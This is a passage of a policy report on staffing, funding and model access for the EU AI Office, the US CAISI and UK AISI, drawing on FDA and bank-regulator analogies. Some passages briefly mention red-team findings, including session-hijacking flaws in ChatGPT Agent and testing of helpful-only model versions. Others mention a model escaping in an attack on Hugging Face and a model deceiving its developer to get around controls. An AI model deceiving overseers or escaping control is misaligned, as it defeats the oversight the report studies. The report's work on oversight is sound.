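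The figure of 71 covers two units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Subtracting the first unit's staff leaves about 35 people in the second, which is responsible for regulation and compliance. The European Commission lists six units in the office, including one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics", and roughly half of the office's staff work in the two that matter most for policing frontier developers.

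The Commission put the office's total staff at more than 125 in autumn 2025 and more than 140 by mid-2026. Forkast, a weaker source, gave a total of roughly 165 in August. That total might include unfilled posts, because AP reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people, and adding 38 to the earlier figure of 125 gives 163.

The EU's AI Office reached its planned launch size roughly two years late. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before the rules on advanced models took effect in August 2025, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. The number of people in the most relevant jobs appears to have more than doubled since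 Voss wrote.

CAISI's annual budget is reported as either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reaches about $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a British budget of $80 million. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies just under $90 million if the loan is counted.

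CAISI has no public headcount comparable to Britain's, according to veda.ng, a personal website. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the British total has stayed near 250, CAISI has about 80 people at most.

### Proposals to enlarge CAISI

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". The committee had already unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, slightly more than its British counterpart has now.

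Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because, FedScoop reports, he could not yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer also reports that a House rule stopped bills from authorising more than $20 million. Even that sum would not be guaranteed, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another, and it can provide less than it authorised. For fiscal 2027, veda.ng gives the budget request as $27 million.

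A loan is also a poor basis for permanent jobs, because the agency cannot promise salaries it may be unable to pay after two years. A smaller but dependable budget may therefore attract more experts than a large temporary one. Transformer expects that putting CAISI into law would help it recruit for the same reason.

### Why London hired faster than Brussels

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring in Brussels. In autumn 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while Transformer reported that technical workers at leading AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales left the office little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. UK AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates but presumably cannot match the companies' packages either, so pay does not fully explain the AI Office's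 difficulty in hiring.

Nationality rules reduce the supply of candidates. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth thought this balance was more a political wish than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that few Europeans have the right expertise and that many of those few prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris. UK AISI, by contrast, advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical jobs.

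Candidates willing to move to Brussels may still have to wait several months for an offer, and some take other jobs in the meantime. These delays affect the whole Commission. Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for human resources, complained in July 2026 that the EU's recruitment office is so slow that it weakens the Commission's ability to compete for talent, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ հանձնաժողովը քննարկում է պաշտոնյաներին այլ երկրներում աշխատելու գործուղելու հարցը* (2026). A staffing review is due to produce final recommendations by the end of 2026. The Commission also plans to hire 1,500 more people, but under a budget that starts in 2028.

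The office has been short of money from the start. When national governments asked in early 2024 how the Commission would finance the new office, the Commission replied that the EU budget for 2021 to 2027 had no extra money for it, according to Euronews (2024).

The office was also slow to fill senior posts. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, whose appointment Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole office, ran the unit in the meantime. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and Politis reported the appointment of Alessandro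 Abate, an Oxford professor, in summer 2026. Such gaps probably discourage other applicants, since researchers like to know who will direct their work.

Yet the Commission can grow a team quickly under the same rules. It planned to double the staff enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, from 100 in 2024 to 200 by the end of 2025, and had 150 by January 2025. These figures come from *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine* (Steger and Khan, 2025), a parliamentary question by two opponents of the expansion. The comparison suggests that pay scales and citizenship rules hinder hiring most when an agency wants rare specialists, and that political priority matters because somebody has to provide the posts.

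Britain prioritised hiring AI specialists from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* reported that the British and American institutes both treated hiring from frontier companies as a measure of success. Less than three months after it was founded, the UK institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at those companies. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could work like a start-up.

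UK AISI's work is also easier to recruit for, because its staff can concentrate on advanced models and do not have to build legal cases or impose fines. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the UK institute to the EU's safety unit.

### What capacity buys before a launch

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests what a larger team can achieve. OpenAI credited UK AISI with finding several flaws and CAISI with finding none, although the two agencies have agreed to share research and testing.

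Staff numbers should matter most when testers have only a short time before release. If each tester works independently and has a 5 percent chance per week of finding a particular flaw, three testers have about a 26 percent chance of finding it in two weeks, while ten have about 64 percent. The larger team is also more likely to include someone who knows an unusual method of attack.

The comparison cannot prove that British money and staff explain the different results, since CAISI may have spent less time on the model. But Transformer reports that UK AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and contributes to other regulators' work. An agency with more staff can test models and still have people free to explain the results to the rest of government.

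### How many evaluators would be enough?

A rough estimate of the staff time needed can show which assumptions matter. According to tportal, the Commission has singled out four dangers: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Suppose testing a new model for each danger takes three people six weeks, or 72 person-weeks in total. If two more people spend four weeks reading the developer's documents and writing the report, a full evaluation takes 80 person-weeks. A lighter evaluation, in which staff repeat only the company's most important tests, might take 40.

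Each evaluator works 44 weeks a year. Half of that time goes on designing new tests, investigating incidents, writing standards and training, which leaves 22 weeks for evaluations. The number of evaluators is then:

evaluators = releases a year × person-weeks per release ÷ 22

| Major releases a year | Evaluators for lighter checks | Evaluators for full checks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 | 44 |
| 24 | 44 | 87 |
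| 36 | 65 | 131 |

The agency would also need managers, lawyers and computing engineers. If it had one such employee for every two evaluators, full checks on 24 releases would take about 131 people.

In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase its 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). On the assumptions above, 160 staff could fully evaluate about 29 models a year. The current 36 could fully evaluate six or seven, or do about 13 lighter checks. Voss had wanted over 200 people to implement the AI rules.

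The call for 160 people is therefore reasonable if the EU wants to test nearly every major release itself. It may not need to, because the AI Act makes developers responsible for evaluating their own most advanced models. The office could examine a sample and save full evaluations for the most worrying cases. Lighter checks on 24 releases would take about 65 people in total, far below 160 but still well above the present number.

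The office still has reasons to want some spare capacity. Developers often release models close together, and six full evaluations due in the same six weeks would keep 80 evaluators busy full-time. The office also has to check the replies to its August requests. If two people spent three weeks on each of 30 companies, this would take 180 person-weeks, more than two full evaluations require. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 would bring the safety and compliance units to about 111 people combined, which would help considerably but would not meet the think tanks' target for the safety team.

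### Ways to add expertise

Special pay is the most direct remedy. Paying 40 specialists an extra $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year. That is about 5 percent of UK AISI's budget but 40 percent of CAISI's normal appropriation, so CAISI would need a larger budget to do it. No agency can match a package worth millions, but it may not have to, because some experts will accept less for interesting public work if the difference is not enormous.

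Kratsios favours "tours of duty", in which experts come from industry for a limited time. This would bring in people who know current methods, but they would take much of their experience with them when they left. If an agency had 40 experts on two-year terms, 20 would leave every year. If each replacement took six months to become useful, the agency would lose ten person-years of work annually, or a quarter of its capacity. With four-year terms, it would lose an eighth. Short terms would also increase movement to and from companies, which can create conflicts of interest.

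Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on EU AI policy, wants secure contracts as well as competitive pay and direct lines of communication. Secure contracts suit the AI Office better than short tours of duty, because an investigation that ends in a fine may last years, and losing a technical witness halfway through would weaken the office's position. The new EU jobs are contract positions, so the length of the contracts will matter.

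Countries could also share expertise. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers how the EU AI Office and UK AISI might work together, using four levels of engagement, from close collaboration to complete separation. The related web article, *Looking ahead*, warns that UK AISI holds companies' confidential information while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model might stop if the results could lead to an EU fine. Test designs and training would be easier to share because they contain no company secrets, and sharing them could save each agency from developing the same test separately.

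Contractors can fill temporary gaps. The AI Office can commission independent evaluations, as Christoph explains, and has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. If each member gave two weeks a year, the panel would contribute 120 person-weeks, enough for one and a half full evaluations under the estimate above. That would help when rare skills are needed, but it can't replace staff. An agency also needs its own experts to decide what a contractor should test and to notice poor work.

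AI tools could do more than any of these measures to increase the number of evaluations an agency can complete. Models can already write test tasks, run them and search long records for signs of trouble. If they halved the work in a full evaluation, 160 people could complete about 58 a year instead of 29. But the best tools may come from the companies under investigation, and a model could miss faults in a closely related model. An agency could reduce these risks by using models from several developers and having people check a random sample of the results. It would then need fewer people for routine testing, but more computing power and at least a few experts who can catch the tools' mistakes.

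### Would more staff reduce capture?

An agency with enough skilled staff does not have to accept a developer's test scores on trust. It can repeat an experiment, ask why the developer stopped after 50 attempts, and reject an unfounded claim that cost justifies a delay. These abilities reduce the information asymmetry that several theories of capture depend on.

They do less to reduce developers' influence over how safety is defined. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) argues that the office still enforces rules using definitions that the companies have partly set. A developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop looking for problems, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, so that outsiders could compare them without every company having to choose alike. Staff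 who only repeat a developer's tests, however well, might miss a danger that the developer chose not to measure. To address this, agencies need experienced people more than computing power, because staff would have to write their own tests and standards.

Hiring more staff does not give an agency legal authority it lacks. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found that it was unclear how EU law applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

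Laffont and Tirole's model implies that an agency with more technical capacity may even be more tempted to hide results, because it finds more flaws and so has more to conceal. Extra testers are therefore most valuable in an agency that rewards them for reporting unwelcome findings.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported. The request could be sincere, and it is good evidence that developers do not always want an ignorant overseer. But CAISI cannot stop a launch. A well-staffed tester without powers gives a developer free expert advice and perhaps some public reassurance, with little risk to its release date. If a company supported giving CAISI's testers the right to publish their findings or delay a dangerous model, that would be better evidence of how much independent scrutiny it will accept.

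## Who pays for the regulator

A bigger staff needs a bigger budget, and whoever supplies the money may gain some influence over the agency. Regulators have three main sources of income. A legislature can vote them an annual sum, called an appropriation. They can charge firms a fee for each application or examination. The law can also make every firm in an industry pay a levy, whether or not it has business with the agency that year.

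| Source of money | What the agency depends on | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Legislators' goodwill and attention | The budget stands still while the industry grows, or politicians cut it after an unwelcome finding |
| Fee per application or examination | Firms' custom, and often its own speed | The agency hurries, or goes easy on firms that could go elsewhere |
| Compulsory levy | The industry's income, and a formula that survives in court | A few large firms supply most of the money, or sue over the formula |

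### Yearly appropriations

Congress has kept CAISI's appropriation at $10 million, although leading members of both parties on the House science committee wanted much more. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment, but the House spending ceiling that Transformer described stood in the way. An agency can therefore convince the legislators who know its work best and still not get the money. Companies can lobby those legislators too, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent more than $5 million on federal lobbying in a single quarter of 2026, over half of CAISI's yearly appropriation.

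Presidents can also threaten an agency's budget, though Congress has the final say. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reports that the White House proposed cutting $993 million that year from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The stated targets were diversity and climate programmes, and CAISI's own budget would reportedly have risen. Congress had largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST, which is some reassurance, but an agency that needs Congress to approve its funding every year still has a reason to avoid annoying its members.

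### Drug fees with a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to review nine in ten drugs on time, within six months for drugs that offered a significant advance and 12 months for others. Congress later shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

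Companies were paying the FDA to decide by a deadline, which it could also meet by rejecting a drug. But missed deadlines were easy to see, and too many could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. The harm from a hasty approval would be uncertain and might take years to appear. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) therefore expected the FDA to rush some approvals through just before the deadline.

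One study examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, the monthly rate of approval for drugs still under review was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. The years before the deadline showed no such peak.

Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after they went on sale. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of getting a serious new safety warning on the label and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because officials had less time at the end of a review to discuss labels and ways of managing risk.

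The safety findings are disputed. Carpenter had already corrected a related study in 2008, admitting mistakes in the data but standing by his conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that, on the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group instead, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about four.

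Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wrote a letter responding to the 2008 study and later co-wrote a reply to the 2012 article. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the article left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear data errors. After correcting the data and allowing for other plausible causes, they found that the link with safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was defending his own agency, but Carpenter's earlier mistakes are a reason to take the criticism seriously.

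The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made drugs less safe. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may have helped patients overall by getting good drugs to them sooner, even if some approvals were hasty.

An AI agency would face a similar temptation if its income depended on finishing each model evaluation within, say, 30 days. A tester who saw something odd on day 28 would know that colleagues might lose their jobs if the evaluation took another week. A deadline could still be reasonable, because a delayed launch is expensive for the developer, but the agency's budget should not depend on meeting it. Congress also had to renew the drug fees in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and each renewal gave companies a chance to bargain over the terms.

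### Banks that could choose their supervisor

Fees are more dangerous when firms can switch regulators. In the United States, a bank's supervisor depends on its charter (its operating licence), and a bank can apply to change charters. From 1989 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, known as thrifts. It received no money from Congress and relied on the fees it charged thrifts, according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2007* (2007).

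The OTS marketed its charter like a product. Its staff took an information booth to banking conferences, and its director, John Reich, told financial executives about the charter's advantages. In its annual report, the OTS promised supervision with "a minimum of burden on the industry".

In March 2007 the OTS let the mortgage lender Countrywide convert its national bank into a thrift (*OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007). The move involved $88.9 billion of assets, nearly 6 percent of the total held by thrifts under the OTS that year. Some observers thought Countrywide was choosing a more tolerant regulator, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which lost Countrywide's bank, also depended mainly on charges to the banks it supervised. Both agencies therefore had a financial reason to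 please the institutions they supervised.

The largest thrift was Washington Mutual, with $300 billion in assets. Its fees made up 12 to 15 percent of the OTS budget between 2005 and 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) describes how the OTS treated the bank. Examiners reported poor lending for five years in a row. The OTS could have fined the bank or ordered it to stop, but it took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank failed. In 2005 the examiner in charge wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" while the bank was not losing much money. Two years later Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent".

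Levin suggested only that the fees "may be" part of the explanation, and there are others. OTS managers seem to have believed that a profitable bank could safely continue its risky lending. The agency also had something close to a dual mandate, to keep thrifts sound and to encourage a competitive industry. The case is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard because no document shows that an official spared the bank to keep its fees.

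The OTS looks worse when compared with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC insured the bank's deposits, so a failure could have drained its insurance fund. It asked to help examine the bank and pressed for a lower safety rating. The OTS refused to let it join an examination, and for several months would not give its examiner a desk at the bank. A Senate staff report later concluded that the OTS had long promoted the interests of the firms it oversaw, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011). By then Congress had ordered the OCC to absorb the OTS, as HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling of OTS* notes.

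In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) tested whether some regulators are generally more lenient than others by studying banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting. The law fixed the rotation in advance, so neither the banks nor the examiners could choose who did each inspection. The study compared state and federal ratings of the same bank, so differences between banks could not explain the results.

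The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The paper found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

This is strong evidence that two agencies can apply identical rules differently, but it does not show that fees were the cause, since state and federal agencies differ in many other ways. It does help explain why a choice of regulator is worth having. Few banks switched between state and federal charters in any year from 1990 to 2004, but an agency may still worry about losing a large bank.

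Frontier developers that sell in Europe cannot avoid the EU AI Office, but they can decline to work with CAISI, whose tests are voluntary. If CAISI charged for each test, it could lose both access to a developer's next model and the fee for testing it after a harsh report. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors create much the same problem.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

A compulsory levy prevents a firm from cutting off its regulator's funding by refusing to cooperate. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay the European Commission a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Insurance Journal reports that the fee is 0.05 percent of a company's annual worldwide net income. The amount also depends on the platform's number of monthly users and on whether the company made a profit or a loss the year before.

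Meta and TikTok argued that the Commission's method was flawed and made their fees disproportionate. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The companies won on procedural grounds, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in an implementing act when the law required a delegated act, which the European Parliament or national governments can block. The court did not rule on the companies' main complaints (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025). It left open, for example, whether the Commission could fairly use other companies' data to estimate how many users a platform had.

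The Commission did not have to return the money while it corrected its mistake, because the court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, according to eucrim. Otherwise, the companies could have removed part of the budget for supervising them by winning on a procedural point. An AI levy would probably attract similar lawsuits, so legislators would do well to put the counting method in the law itself.

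### What a levy on AI developers would raise

New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering one of its duties. Under a broader levy of 0.1 percent of revenue, a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would pay $10 million a year, as much as Congress now gives CAISI.

The revenues in the next table are invented. They describe an industry in which two companies earn most of the money.

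| Developer | Yearly revenue | Levy at 0.1% | Share of the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 million | 50% |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | 30% |
| C | $10 billion | $10 million | 10% |
| Ten smaller developers | $1 billion each | $10 million in total | 10% in total |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | 100% |

Developer A would pay five times CAISI's $10 million appropriation from Congress, and the whole levy would raise the $100 million that Obernolte thought the agency would eventually need. If CAISI also kept its appropriation, developers A and B would supply about 73 percent of its income, and the three largest developers about 82 percent. By comparison, Washington Mutual never supplied more than 15 percent of the OTS budget.

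That concentration matters less than it would with voluntary fees, because A could not take its money elsewhere. But the agency's income would still rise and fall with A's revenue. If a safety test delayed a launch and cost A $1 billion in sales, the agency would lose $1 million, or 1 percent of the levy. If A's revenue fell by half, the agency would lose $25 million and might have to dismiss staff.

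Legislators could avoid this by fixing the total at $100 million and dividing it among developers according to revenue. If A's revenue then fell by half, A would pay about $33 million, B's bill would rise from $30 million to $40 million, and the agency's income would stay the same. B would resent paying more because a rival had done badly, but the agency would have no financial reason to protect A's sales.

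Revenue is also a safer basis than profit. If the law charged 0.05 percent of profit instead, Developer A would pay $2.5 million in a year when it made a $5 billion profit and nothing in a year when it made a loss. Fast-growing companies often spend more than they earn, so the agency could lose its funding just as its work was increasing. A revenue levy is harder to define for a company such as Google, because the law would have to specify whether advertising income counts.

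### Rules that limit the dependence

Experience in other industries supports three rules for an AI levy. The law should set the amount and the method of calculation, and should not expire every few years. Developers should owe the same sum whether the agency clears a model, criticises it or takes longer than they would like. No developer should be able to choose a different overseer or reduce its bill by refusing a test.

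These rules limit what a company can do to the agency's budget, but they do not stop politicians from using the budget to pressure the agency. If the agency needed Congress's approval every year to spend the levy, it would depend on legislators almost as much as it does now. If nobody outside the agency controlled its spending, it could waste the money or expand needlessly. Congress could reduce both risks by setting the total for five years at a time and having independent auditors publish yearly accounts, although a later Congress could still change the law.

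## How regulators get access to models and company information

A levy could pay for testers and computing power, but these are of little use until a developer provides a model to test. CAISI and UK AISI get models through agreements with developers, often before release. The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand much deeper access, but mainly to models already on the market.

### A pre-deployment test from start to finish

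Under a voluntary agreement, the developer starts the process, because outsiders seldom know that a new model is nearly ready. The US institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covered access to "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That wording leaves the company some discretion over what to offer.

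The developer then supplies one or more versions of the model. The ordinary version refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the testers learn that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could answer without them. So they also want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Testing this version shows what a criminal could do with the model after stealing it or defeating its safeguards.

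UK AISI received helpful-only versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent when it tested their safeguards in 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checked for misuse. Live signals from the classifiers also helped government testers, presumably because they could see immediately which attacks had been flagged.

NIST's notice of CAISI's 2026 agreements mentions no minimum testing period, so outsiders don't know how much time testers can count on, and it probably depends on the launch date. METR, a private evaluator, wrote that OpenAI had given it less time with o3 than with earlier models, and not enough data or access to the model's reasoning for a robust assessment, as *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* reported. An agency testing under voluntary terms has no stronger right to more time than a private evaluator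 does.

Developers need test results quickly so that they can fix flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that, in certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's trial attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses across ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Given CAISI's findings in 2025, its absence from the credits for GPT-5.6 doesn't show that its testers lack the skill to find such flaws.

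Other parts of government may also see the results. Evaluators from several US agencies can join CAISI's tests, some of them in classified facilities, and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared its findings with the US institute, according to Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

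The developer decides what to say about a government test of its model in the documents it publishes with the model. The agency that ran the test can publish its own account if its agreements and its superiors allow, but CAISI had stopped publishing research by November 2026. If the agency publishes nothing, the public may hear about the test only from the developer.

Even with generous access, regulators can learn only so much from testing a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. A model that behaves well during six weeks of laboratory tests may soon encounter situations after release that no tester anticipated.

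### What a company can withhold or take back

| | Access by agreement (CAISI, UK AISI) | Access by law (EU AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The developer offers a model, or the agency asks for one | The Commission issues a formal decision |
| Stage | Before and after release | Mainly after release |
| What testers get | Whatever the developer agrees to supply | Whatever the decision specifies, which can include all the access that the company's employees have, and more |
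| Deadline for access | The two sides negotiate it | The decision sets it |
| If the developer refuses | The agency has no legal remedy | The Commission can impose a fine |

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, roughly two a month since the first agreements, which shows that developers cooperate often. But NIST's notice lists no material that a company must hand over and no penalty for refusing, and it describes the fixes that follow a test as "voluntary product improvements". A developer could apparently supply a weaker version of its model, withhold its training records or stop taking part, and CAISI could do little about it.

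The government can change the terms too. When CAISI announced its newest agreements in May, it said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has kept to an agreement if they don't know its terms.

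A third party can also interfere with an agreement, even when the parties to it have no dispute. For example, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected in May 2026 that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The objection is fair when the developer disagrees, but slightly overstated in general, since CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent led to a fix within a day.

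A bill proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing compulsory for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, through a programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, and could not release a model without taking part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but the government would hold copies of several companies' most valuable property.

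### Access by law in the EU

The AI Act lets the European Commission ask for documents first and for the model later. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must already write, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

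The second power is to evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then evaluate a model if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. In the second case, it can act even if the company's answers were adequate.

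The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Its officials may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. They can specify how fast the system must respond, so a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

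Under the same rules, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that can read the test questions in its logs could fix the weaknesses they expose before the evaluation ends, leave similar ones alone and get a better result than the model deserves.

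The office has used only the first of these powers so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them two days later, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong. The safety requests covered how developers protect models against theft "by humans or AI", what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models in use.

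Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said that about ten companies had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so reports of more than 30 copyright requests may wrongly include the safety requests. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, which suggests that it expects to rely on outside tests as well as its own.

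A legal power to demand information is useful even when companies volunteer some, as the questions about the summer's hacks show. The EU AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. CAISI could have asked the same questions but could not have required answers. In early December the Commission told Bloomberg it was still assessing the companies' replies.

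Because the AI Act exempts testing, the law is weakest before release, when voluntary testing is most useful. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the office would gain its rights over a dangerous unreleased model only after the model had escaped. People familiar with the matter suggested a broader reading to Bloomberg, in which the hacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts reject both readings, the EU will need agreements like the British ones to see models early.

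### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report incidents. These reports can alert officials to problems in models that no government has tested, and several similar reports might reveal a weakness that every company shares.

The value of incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. When Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two bills before they became law, the triggers included an unauthorised person gaining access to a model. California's final text covers unauthorised access to the weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

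No one is known to have died or been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Under the state's rules, the developer would probably have to report such an attack only if it concluded that its model had deceived it and that the danger had materially increased. A company could honestly decide that neither was true, and the state would then learn about the attack from the news.

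A better trigger would be an event that takes little judgement to identify, such as a model reaching any outside computer that its developer had not authorised it to use. Officials would receive more trivial reports, but they could sort them by severity themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law, so a broader definition may be hard to pass.

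### Does the fear of losing access soften reports?

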